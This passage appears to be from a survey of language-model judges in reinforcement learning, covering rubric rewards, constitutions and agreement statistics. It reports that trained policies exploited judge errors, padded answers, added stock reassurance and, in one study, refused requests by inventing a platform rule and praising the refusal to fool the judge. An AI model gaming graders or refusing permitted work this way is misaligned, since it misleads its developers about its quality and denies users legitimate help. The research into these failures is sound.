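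### From a medical question to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write rubrics for about 40,000 medical and science questions, working from a reference answer to each. A rubric had 7.5 criteria on average, each with a weight w. The judge marks each criterion c as 1 (met) or 0 (unmet), and the reward is the weighted share that the answer meets:

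reward = (w_1 × c_1 + … + w_k × c_k) / (w_1 + … + w_k)

One of their questions is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a full deficit of 780 units but recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too fast can cause harm. The table applies shortened versions of the rubric's criteria to two invented answers. The first calculates 780 units and recommends giving all of it. The second recommends 150 in a couple of sentences and warns against going faster.

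| Criterion | Weight | Full dose | Short and safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculates the deficit with the standard formula | 1.0 | met | – |
| Recommends about 150 units over four hours | 1.0 | – | met |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | 0.7 | – | met |
| Shows the calculation, then the reduced dose | 0.7 | – | – |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values correctly | 0.7 | met | – |
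| Says that the deficit is severe and calls for caution | 0.3 | – | – |
| Mentions the risks of correcting too fast | 0.9 | – | met |
| Reward | 5.3 | 0.32 | 0.49 |

The safe answer scores only slightly higher than the dangerous one. Suppose the dangerous answer shows its calculation and calls the deficit severe, but mentions neither a reduced dose nor caution. A lenient judge might still credit it with the fourth and sixth criteria because it meets half of each. It would then earn 0.51 and outscore the safe answer. This would be a verdict error, because the judge misapplied the rubric.

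A third answer meets all seven criteria but also invents a drug interaction. Even a flawless judge would give it the full reward of 1 because of a rubric error: no criterion covers invented facts.

Rubrics are attractive on hard tasks mainly because they give partial credit. Even if no answer in a group of 16 rollouts is fully satisfactory, the rollouts will usually meet different criteria and so still produce a gradient.

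### A weak judge and a strong one

The main evidence on how these errors affect training comes from *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science questions. In each domain, they trained one policy against a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and one against a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the policies' answers with the same rubrics, but its grades were not used in training.

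Before training, the paper compared each judge's verdicts with the panel's majority vote. In medicine, the weak judge wrongly credited a criterion in 10.3% of verdicts and wrongly rejected one in 6.8%. In science, the figures were 19.8% and 4.4%. The paper calls these false positive and false negative rates, but they are shares of *all* verdicts. Converting them into the usual rates requires knowing how many criteria the answers met. The panel gave the untrained policy about 25% of the available reward in medicine and 30% in science, so the last four columns below assume that the answers met 30% of the criteria.

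| Judge and domain | Wrongly credited | Wrongly rejected | False positive rate | True positive rate | J | Credited criteria really met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, medicine | 10.3% | 6.8% | 15% | 77% | 0.63 | 69% |
| Weak, science | 19.8% | 4.4% | 28% | 85% | 0.57 | 56% |
| Strong, medicine | 4.8% | 3.2% | 7% | 89% | 0.82 | 85% |
| Strong, science | 5.5% | 2.4% | 8% | 92% | 0.84 | 83% |

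The base-rate problem also applies to single criteria. If only 5% of answers met a demanding medical criterion and the error rates stayed the same, about 22% of the answers that the weak judge credited with meeting it would actually meet it, compared with about 41% for the strong judge.

The weak judge made more errors in the criteria it newly credited as training went on, whereas random errors at its J of about 0.6 should only slow learning. Mahmoud and colleagues graded answers to 300 held-out questions in each domain every 25 steps. They looked at the criteria that the training judge had not credited at the previous checkpoint but now did, and counted a new credit as wrong if all three panel models rejected it. Under the weak judge, the share of new credits that were wrong rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and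 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Medical policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained against the weak judge, showed about the same rise as the 7-billion-parameter one.

This measure can rise even if the policy isn't learning to exploit the judge. Once real improvement slows, fewer new credits are correct, so random false positives that come and go between checkpoints make up a larger share of them. But in the medical run with the weak judge, the answers also got worse. The panel's reward peaked at 0.38 and then fell to 0.36, while the training judge's reward kept rising. The policy's score on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200 and then fell to 27.7%. The policy trained against the strong judge finished at 31.6%. Each setting had only one run, though.

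The exploited errors were ordinary grading mistakes, which a language model sorted by type. In 36% of cases, the judge gave credit when the answer met only part of a criterion with several parts, as in the bicarbonate example. In 35%, it credited something the answer only implied, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, in nearly the same proportions. A policy can exploit them on almost any question by writing something vaguely relevant.

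### Criteria that judges dispute

Overall agreement rates include many criteria that any competent judge would grade correctly. For *RubricEval*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected harder criteria from instruction-following benchmarks. Four judges first graded whole checklists, and the researchers discarded every criterion on which all four agreed. The judges then reconsidered the disputed criteria individually, and the 2,034 they now agreed on form the easy set. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 read the judges' arguments about the rest, and the 1,452 criteria on which these two models agreed form the hard set.

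| Judge | Balanced accuracy, easy set | Balanced accuracy, hard set | J, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.4% | 56.0% | 0.12 |
| Qwen3-235B | 89.9% | 63.9% | 0.28 |
| o3-mini | 87.2% | 70.2% | 0.40 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 89.6% | 75.9% | 0.52 |

Balanced accuracy among the 12 judges that graded the hard set ranged from 55.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 84.8% for o3. Because o3 had helped to write the labels, its lead is weak evidence that it is a better judge. Small differences between judges are also weak evidence, since people who labeled a sample of 160 criteria from the two sets agreed with the benchmark's label on only 85%. The hard set contains criteria on which judges disagree, and nobody has checked whether policies also rarely meet those criteria.

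Pan and colleagues also found that GPT-4.1's balanced accuracy was 82% when it judged criteria one at a time and 70% when it graded the whole checklist at once. The comparison is biased against whole-checklist grading, because the benchmark includes only criteria that judges disagreed about when grading that way. Mahmoud and colleagues had their judges grade the whole rubric in one call. When they tried judging criteria one at a time on a medical sample, agreement with human experts changed by less than 1.5 points. For ordinary criteria, the extra calls may therefore improve accuracy only slightly.

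### How quickly a policy finds a planted bias

Real judges have many biases at once, so it is hard to tell which one a policy has exploited. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted one bias at a time. They trained Qwen3-4B on a rubric score plus a bonus of 0.5 for any answer with a chosen feature. The four features were certain words, a blessing, praise of the answer itself, and a particular layout. They tried each one on both medical questions and instruction following.

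The policies exploited the bias in six of the eight runs. In the table, the odds ratio compares how common the feature was in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps. A value below 1 means the feature was more common in unsuccessful answers. The last column compares each policy with one trained without the bonus. The comparison uses HealthBench for the medical runs and IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, for the others.

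| Task | Rewarded feature | Step at which exploitation began | Odds ratio | Change in benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Blessings | 68 | 1.02 | −4.2 |
| Medical | Certain words | 91 | 0.91 | −3.0 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 116 | 1.09 | −6.0 |
| Instructions | Layout | 301 | 0.86 | −6.0 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | −11.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | −9.6 |

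Wang and colleagues conclude that a policy finds a bias sooner when the rewarded feature tends to occur in good answers. This makes sense because the feature adds 0.5 to an answer's reward, but if answers with the feature tend to be poor, part of that bonus only offsets their lower rubric scores. Six runs are too few to establish the pattern firmly, and even these six don't follow it perfectly.

The biases that policies took longest to exploit did the most damage. Self-praise tended to appear in bad answers, so rewarding it also reinforced their other flaws. Similarly, the phrases that led to collapse in Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments tended to appear in wrong outputs. A developer who stopped monitoring after 400 steps would have seen no sign of a problem in either self-praise run. The two biases that no policy exploited might also have been exploited in longer runs.

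Wang and colleagues also designed an agent that searches training logs for such shortcuts without seeing how the reward was built. It flagged all six hacked runs, and the better version estimated the start of exploitation to within 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors that read each step separately missed three of the six.

### What the rubric leaves out

Verdict errors are only part of the problem, so a stronger judge alone would not solve it. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare answers from the medical policy trained against the strong judge with answers from the original model on 500 questions. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it did not.

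Without the rubric, they rated the trained policy 1.07 points higher for completeness on a seven-point scale, but lower for factual correctness (by 0.85), relevance (by 1.10) and conciseness (by 2.91). The average answer had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to what the rubrics reward. Criteria that require something to be present, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a clear layout, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that penalize errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. The second kind is harder to write, because it is nearly impossible to list every way an answer could go wrong. During training, the share of criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second.

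The policy also doesn't have the rubric when it answers. Adding the criteria to the prompt raised the untrained model's score from the panel in medicine from 0.25 to 0.75, so the model could already write most of what the rubrics rewarded and mainly lacked information about which points would count. If extra material isn't penalized, the natural response is to cover everything. Longer answers contained more false claims, but mostly because they contained more claims. The number of "presence" criteria an answer met had almost no correlation with the *share* of its claims that were false.

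The judges without the rubric were still told to score conciseness and relevance, to count false claims, and to put a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, accurate answer. These instructions amount to a general rubric that penalizes exactly what the training rubrics ignored, and different instructions might have produced a majority smaller than 78.4%. On HealthBench questions, where training lengthened the policy's answers less, the judges preferred the untrained model only about 57% of the time, excluding ties. The fall in factual correctness is harder to attribute to the judges' instructions.

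A better judge still reduced the loss in quality. By the same kind of rating, overall quality fell by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science after training against the weak judge, compared with 0.95 and 0.31 after training against the strong judge. Verdict errors therefore account for more than half of the weak judge's loss in both domains.

Better rubrics also help. Gunjal and colleagues used several kinds of rubric to train policies on about 3,500 HealthBench questions, then tested the policies on 1,000 other questions.

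| Reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's overall score, no rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| Judge's overall score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without the reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model with the reference answer | 35.9% |

Giving the rubric writer the reference answer raised scores by about 4 points, although the best of several models that wrote rubrics without it came within 2 points of the score with it. A fixed list of generic criteria for all questions did worse than rubrics written for each question. All of these scores may overstate how well the method works, because Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and also name it as the evaluation judge, so a policy that had learned to exploit its errors would still have scored well.

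They also found that leaving out all criteria about pitfalls made no difference to the score, which was 37.2% either way. This may not be evidence against adding more penalties to rubrics. They suspect that model-written pitfalls are too generic to catch real mistakes. HealthBench also gives most of its weight to what an answer includes, so its scores would barely reflect the benefit of better pitfall criteria.

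The harm from an omission depends on what is missing. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which reversing the criteria cut a score from 23.4 to 2.9, while incomplete rubrics did much less harm. According to *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the omissions that matter most are criteria that separate excellent answers from merely great ones, because a well-trained policy produces answers in that range. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing rubrics before training starts. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides a random subset of the criteria at each training step. This may make errors in the judge's verdicts harder to exploit, but it can't add a penalty that the rubric lacks.

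### When the trusted evaluator is also a model

All these findings depend on an evaluator that the researchers trust more than the training judge, and that evaluator is nearly always another language model. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) acknowledges that its stronger "gold" judge is not ground truth. An experiment at Meta and Yale shows that trust in such an evaluator can be badly misplaced.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-OSS-120B as the gold judge. The researchers trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores, trained policies against the smaller judges, and had the gold judge grade the results. When the smaller judges gave a score without reasoning first, every policy eventually scored high with its own judge and low with the gold judge. Larger judges only delayed this. Giving a 14-billion-parameter judge rubrics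 written by the gold judge raised its agreement with the gold scores from 87.8 to 89.7 (out of 100), but policies still hacked it.

Small judges that reasoned before scoring did not solve the problem, although the gold judge also gave their policies high scores. A policy based on Llama-3.1-8B had learned to refuse the request, invent a platform rule that prohibited it, mark the response as finished, and add a note praising the refusal. It did this in all of the roughly 100 examples the researchers inspected. The researchers rewrote the gold judge's instructions to warn against the trick, but this did not help. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge for the Arena-Hard benchmark, where the policy scored 89.6% in creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5.

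The small reasoning judges had learned from the gold judge's written reasoning and may have picked up its weaknesses. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without that reasoning, the policies fooled only the judge they were trained against. So an evaluator is most likely to miss an exploit when the evaluator resembles the training judge, because the usual warning sign, a gap between the two judges' scores, then never appears.

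GPT-OSS-120B is also the strong judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments. The panel's rewards stayed close to GPT-OSS-120B's throughout training, which is reassuring because two of the panel's three models came from other companies. But those runs lasted fewer than 500 steps, and Liu and colleagues' policies learned their trick only after roughly 700 to 1,000 steps, though the setups differ too much to compare step counts directly.

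The panel's models were only about as accurate as the strong judge they were grading. On about 3,200 expert verdicts in each domain, they scored between 79 and 81 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives met and unmet criteria equal weight. The strong judge scored 80 and the weak one 75 to 76, a modest gap between the two training judges. Requiring all three panel models to reject a credit makes the count of wrong credits conservative only if the models don't share the same mistakes.

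The same paper includes a check that needs no judge. The researchers sampled answers from the policy with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those answers were without the rubric. A shrinking difference means the policy has learned to write as if it could see the criteria. Under the weak judge, the difference stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the panel's peak, so a developer could have used it to decide when to stop. But the check can't detect errors in the rubric. In the strong-judge runs, the difference kept shrinking to the end, even as the panel without the rubric came to prefer the original model.

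Human experts could settle more of this by comparing answers from before and after training. Mahmoud and colleagues validated their panel against expert labels for answers by GPT-4 models, not for answers by the policies they trained.

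## Judges that apply a constitution

A constitution has to cover any request a user might make, so its principles are general, and two of them can lead to different answers to the same request. A judge has to work out which principles apply and which takes priority before it can decide whether an output complies.

### From a principle to a reward

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic developed a method to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harmful outputs. They wrote 16 short principles and had language models apply them. Under one principle, the better response is the one that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give.

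First, a model criticized and rewrote its own responses to harmful requests, and the researchers fine-tuned a policy on the rewritten versions. Reinforcement learning then worked as follows:

1. The policy writes two responses to a prompt meant to provoke harmful output.
2. A second model, the feedback model, reads both responses and one principle drawn at random, and chooses the better response.
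3. The probabilities it gives to the two choices become the label for that pair.
4. A preference model, which is a reward model trained on comparisons, learns from 182,831 of these labels and 135,296 human judgments of helpfulness.
5. The preference model's score is the reward.

A principle may be badly worded or irrelevant to the prompt, and the feedback model may misapply it. The preference model is not given the principles, so it may learn a surface feature that preferred responses happen to share, which the policy can then exploit. Bai and colleagues saw signs of this when they trained for too long. Their policies became overly harsh, or added stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to harmful prompts.

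Before that point, crowdworkers rated the method's policies as less harmful than policies trained on human harmlessness labels. Part of this advantage may come from the rating instructions, since the crowdworkers had to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses, and the older human labels had rewarded evasiveness.

The labels from step 3 can also preserve doubt. If a label gives response A a probability t of being better, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when

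r_A − r_B = log(t / (1 − t))

A label of 0.99 therefore pushes the two scores 4.6 points apart, while a label of 0.6 pushes them only 0.4 points apart. When the feedback model reasoned before choosing, nearly all its probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and the policies learned to give more extreme responses. Keeping the probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6 gave better results.

Drawing principles at random can have a similar effect. Suppose one kind of response wins under 12 of the 16 principles and loses under the other four. Its labels average 0.75 over many similar pairs, and the score gap is 1.1. The conflict between principles makes the gap smaller, but the preference model still scores that kind of response higher.

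### How laboratories use these documents now

Anthropic published a new constitution in January 2026. Earlier versions listed standalone rules, while this one explains the reasons for its principles (InfoQ, *Anthropic Releases Updated Constitution for Claude*, 2026). According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, Claude uses the document to write several kinds of training data, including relevant conversations, responses that fit its values, and rankings of possible responses. The rankings most resemble the 2022 comparisons. But Anthropic says its approach has changed significantly since it began training Claude models in 2023, so the five steps above don't describe its current training.

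OpenAI trains its models to follow its Model Spec and evaluates them against it. The Spec has hard rules that users and developers can't override, and defaults that they can. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that different behaviors often need different training techniques. It says deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about written rules before it answers, helps but isn't a complete solution.

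*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's test suite for measuring compliance with its Model Spec. GPT-5 Thinking reads the Spec, a conversation and a short rubric, then scores the response from 1 to 7. A median of 6 or 7 across five such scores counts as compliant. Guo and Wolfe found that adding a rubric for each of the 596 prompts made grading more accurate, although in theory the Spec alone should be enough.

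OpenAI's models complied on 72% to 89% of the prompts. GPT-5 Thinking, which was also the grader, scored highest. It may be the most compliant model, but a model that interprets an unclear passage in a certain way will probably both follow that interpretation and reward it when grading. Taking the median of five scores reduces random variation in the judge's verdicts but doesn't remove its consistent biases.

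Microsoft released a draft code of conduct for its AI in September 2026 but has not yet trained models on it. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, calls the code a constitution of sorts for future models in an interview carried by The Indian Express, *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*. The company planned to revise the code after a public consultation and use it to guide development from 2027, according to ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*. One consultation question was where the language is "too loose to evaluate".

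### Scenarios that set principles against each other

The most direct evidence on that question comes from Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*. They looked for requests that a constitution does not settle, using OpenAI's Model Spec because it was the only detailed one public at the time.

The researchers began with a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as "national sovereignty" and "diplomatic cooperation". They drew 150,000 random pairs and had three models write a user request for each pair that forces a choice between the two values. The models also rewrote each request twice, once with the user leaning toward each value. In one request, a user has a board meeting in 30 minutes and wants a paragraph promising that a move to cloud computing will cut costs by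 50%, with no caveats. After removing refusals and incomplete attempts, the researchers had more than 410,000 scenarios.

Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI then answered the scenarios. For each scenario, Claude 4 Opus described a range of possible answers, from strongly opposing a value (0) to strongly favoring it (6), and placed each model's answer on that range. The disagreement score is the standard deviation of the 12 scores on whichever of the two values divides the models more. A scenario counted as high-disagreement at 1.5 or above, which requires at least two models to be three or more points apart. Finally, the researchers removed near-duplicate scenarios, keeping those with the most disagreement where possible.

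A scenario therefore counts as hard in this study when strong models respond to it differently. The study did not measure pass rates, which would require knowing which responses are right.

### Three judges and one document

To check compliance, Zhang and colleagues gave three judges the whole Model Spec, a scenario, and a response from one of five OpenAI models. Each judge reasoned about possible violations and called the response compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. The researchers counted non-compliant and ambiguous verdicts as flags.

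Of 5,000 responses, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Claude agreed with o3 on 67.5% of the responses and with Gemini on 72.4%, while o3 and Gemini agreed on 76.8%.

Some of this agreement would occur by chance. The three judges flagged 40% of responses on average. Two judges who each flagged a random 40% would both flag 16% and both clear 36%, so they would agree 52% of the time without reading anything. Fleiss' kappa measures how far a group of judges gets beyond that level:

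kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The judges' average observed agreement was 72.25%, and the agreement expected by chance was 52%, so their kappa was (0.7225 − 0.52) / 0.48, or 0.42. That is less than halfway from chance agreement (0) to perfect agreement (1).

The pairwise figures also show that all three judges gave the same verdict on 58% of the responses. Claude disagreed with the other two on 18% of all responses, o3 on 14% and Gemini on 9%.

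Because the judges split so often, the verdict can depend more on the voting rule than on the responses. Among the scenarios on which OpenAI's models disagreed most, a majority of judges flagged all five models' responses in 9.7%. When one judge's flag was enough, the figure was 49.4%.

In one disputed case, a parent who plans to homeschool wants a science curriculum that leaves out evolution and climate change but still prepares the children for college. The model provided a detailed outline without the two topics. The judge o3 found the response compliant because the request was permissible, the outline contained no false statements, and the response gently mentioned the value of a well-rounded education. Claude 4 Sonnet found it non-compliant because, under the Spec, responses should be factually accurate and emphasize the positions with the strongest scientific support, and the model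 had deliberately omitted two well-established theories.

The two judges disagree about whether an accurate but deliberately incomplete answer counts as factual. Neither overlooked anything, and the principle can be read either way. Zhang and colleagues checked the disputes they collected and concluded that most come from similar differences in interpretation rather than carelessness.

The judges' strictness also varied with the case. When a user asked how a bank's loan algorithm works, the model gave a simplified educational example. This time Claude accepted the response, while o3 rejected it for lacking a disclaimer about financial advice. Moving a threshold could correct for a judge that was always too strict, but not for one whose strictness depends on the subject.

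### Definitions that settle more cases

If unclear wording causes the disputes, clearer wording should reduce them. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) tests this with constitutions written at Cisco, one for each of several categories of harmful content. The harassment constitution has more than 300 lines, including required elements, decision rules, notes on borderline cases and worked examples. Three people and three models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1) used the same constitutions to label 392 conversations from HarmBench, a safety benchmark. The table shows how often the members of each group disagreed among themselves on whether somebody was trying to cause or obtain harm.

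| Category | People, splits per 1,000 conversations | Models, splits per 1,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 |
| Nonviolent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 |
| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 |

The models agreed more often than the people in every category, but the difference is large only for nonviolent crime. It is about two conversations out of 392 for harassment and about four for hate speech. In many of the cases where the models' majority label differed from the people's, the people had filed the conversation under a related category or reacted to alarming words without working through the rules. Berlin and Swanda argue that documents this long are more than a person can keep in mind while labeling.

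The models also agreed much more with one another when they had the full constitution instead of a one-paragraph definition. On ordinary chatbot conversations, GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed about harassing intent 22.9 times per 1,000 with the paragraph and 0.4 times with the constitution. Because harmful conversations are rare, raw rates like these can make judges look more consistent than they are. Two judges who each flagged a random 1% of conversations would disagree only about 20 times per 1,000, even though their agreement would be no better than chance (a kappa of zero). Part of the reduction may also come from the constitution's many exclusions, which leave fewer conversations to flag and therefore to disagree about.

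These results are compatible with the kappa of 0.42. Each Cisco document defines one category and was revised until most borderline cases had a ruling. The Model Spec covers all of a model's behavior, and Zhang and colleagues searched for cases it leaves open.

Even with the detailed documents, the three strongest models still disagreed 191 times on the ordinary conversations. Most of the disputes that the researchers examined were truly ambiguous, and the models cited different provisions that were all real. For example, a rule about slurs could conflict with an exclusion for educational material. Somebody has to make another ruling to settle such a case.

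### What agreement proves

If every response in the Model Spec study had a correct verdict, at least one of the three judges was wrong whenever they disagreed. They disagreed on 42% of the responses, so their average error rate was at least 14%. It could be much higher, because all three judges can be wrong even when they agree.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how often judges agree on a wrong answer, using tasks with trusted labels. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The nine judges were unanimous on 319 pairs and wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

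A standard formula converts the average correlation between judges' errors, ρ, into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Nine judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation, ρ, could not raise that number above 1/ρ, or about 2.6. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike, and judges from different companies were almost as strongly correlated as judges from the same one. The panel was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and its best member was right on 71.8%.

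Some of those pairs are ambiguous, and a judge that agrees with a minority of people counts as wrong. But the panel had only 2.7 effective votes even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. It had 2.0 on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses, as the feedback model does in Constitutional AI.

Newer judges are more accurate but no more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs from RewardBench and 300 safety comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF.

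| Test | Average accuracy of one judge | Error correlation | Effective votes | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 71% | 0.60 | 1.4 | 68.0% |

A majority vote was slightly less accurate than the average judge on the safety comparisons, which are closer to what a constitution judge does.

The number of effective votes does not predict a panel's accuracy. When Hossain and colleagues combined six frontier judges with five weaker open ones, the effective votes on RewardBench rose to 3.8, but the majority was right less often (91.5%) than with the three judges in the table. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports on a panel of 21 judge configurations for labeling products in online shops. The panel had only 2.6 effective votes but outperformed every individual member. A panel can therefore be worth using even if a unanimous vote is much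 weaker evidence than it would be from the same number of independent judges.

None of these correlations comes from conflicts between principles. Measuring one there would require trusted labels for the disputed cases.

### Accuracy without an agreed answer

Such labels may not exist. OpenAI acknowledges that models often face questions with no single morally correct answer that everyone would accept, and that greater intelligence doesn't determine which trade-offs to make. In mathematics, a judge that can solve the problem can also check the answer, but on these questions a better judge is only a partial solution.

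Zhang and colleagues found several ways in which the text fails to settle a case. Sometimes two principles conflict. If a request carries some risk but also has a legitimate research use, helping violates a safety principle and refusing violates the instruction to assume good intentions. In other cases a key term is open to interpretation. When asked about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions, one model's answer emphasized fairness and another's emphasized the market. The judges found that neither was objective, but it isn't clear what a fully objective answer would have looked like.

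The constitution's text can also be too coarse. When a user in danger asked how to build a weapon from household items, every model refused, but some suggested other ways to stay safe and others offered no alternatives. The judges found all the responses compliant. A reward based on that verdict would give the policy no gradient toward the more helpful refusals.

With no correct verdicts to compare against, a judge's true positive rate, false positive rate and J can only be calculated relative to somebody's reading of the constitution. The figures below treat one judge's verdicts as correct and score another judge's against them, using the flag rates and pairwise agreement above.

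| Judge | Reading taken as correct | True positive rate | False positive rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | o3 | 65% | 28% | 0.37 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 22% | 0.47 |
| o3 | Claude 4 Sonnet | 81% | 47% | 0.34 |
| o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83% | 33% | 0.49 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 4 Sonnet | 85% | 41% | 0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 | 81% | 31% | 0.50 |

All six values are well above zero, so a policy trained to satisfy one judge would at first tend to satisfy the others too. But the average includes responses like the homeschool curriculum, on which the judges give opposite verdicts. On those responses, J is negative if the other judge's reading is right.

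### What disagreement does to the reward

When judges disagree, how the developer combines their verdicts determines whether the training signal weakens or just favors one side. In an invented group of 16 rollouts on the homeschool request, eight leave out evolution and climate change, and eight include them. Two of the three judges accept only the rollouts that leave the topics out, and the third accepts only those that include them. The table gives the average GRPO advantage of the rollouts that leave the topics out.

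| Source of the reward | Average advantage |
|---|---|
| One judge from the majority | +1 |
| Majority vote | +1 |
| Average of the three verdicts | +1 |
| One judge drawn at random for each group | +0.33 |
| One of two opposed judges drawn at random for each group | 0 |

Averaging the verdicts gives the two kinds of rollout rewards of 2/3 and 1/3 instead of 1 and 0. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which restores the full advantage of +1, so the policy gets the same push as if the judges had been unanimous. If the rollouts also differ in ways the judges agree on, the standard deviation is larger, and averaging does weaken the push somewhat.

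Drawing a judge at random weakens the training signal to a third of its size, but the signal still favors the majority's reading on average, as in Plesner and colleagues' runs with a minority of groups inverted. The signal cancels only when the readings are evenly balanced, and the policy then drifts with whichever judge is drawn.

With only one judge, nothing shows that its reading of the constitution is disputed. The policy learns that reading, and the rising reward looks like better compliance. For instance, if a policy trained against o3 on requests like the one about loans, the easiest way to earn reward might be to add a financial disclaimer to anything involving money. The stock reassurance that Bai and colleagues saw could have developed in a similar way.

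Bai and colleagues measured lower harmfulness ratings after training against a constitution, and harsh or formulaic responses after too much of it. Their findings about softer labels and varied principles rest mainly on qualitative comparisons. Zhang and colleagues, Berlin and Swanda and Kohli measured judges' verdicts but did not train a policy on them. The effect of disagreement on a policy is therefore inferred from the arithmetic, with support from experiments in which policies learned to exploit rubric judges.

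Zhang and colleagues take strong disagreement among OpenAI's models as a sign that unclear passages in the Spec produced inconsistent training signals, because OpenAI trains all its models to follow the same Spec. In their samples, a majority of judges flagged all five OpenAI models in 5.1% of the scenarios on which those models disagreed strongly, compared with 1.1% of scenarios drawn at random, which fits that explanation. But the five models also differ in size, age and how much they reason before answering, and any of these differences could make them respond differently to a hard request even if the Spec were clear.
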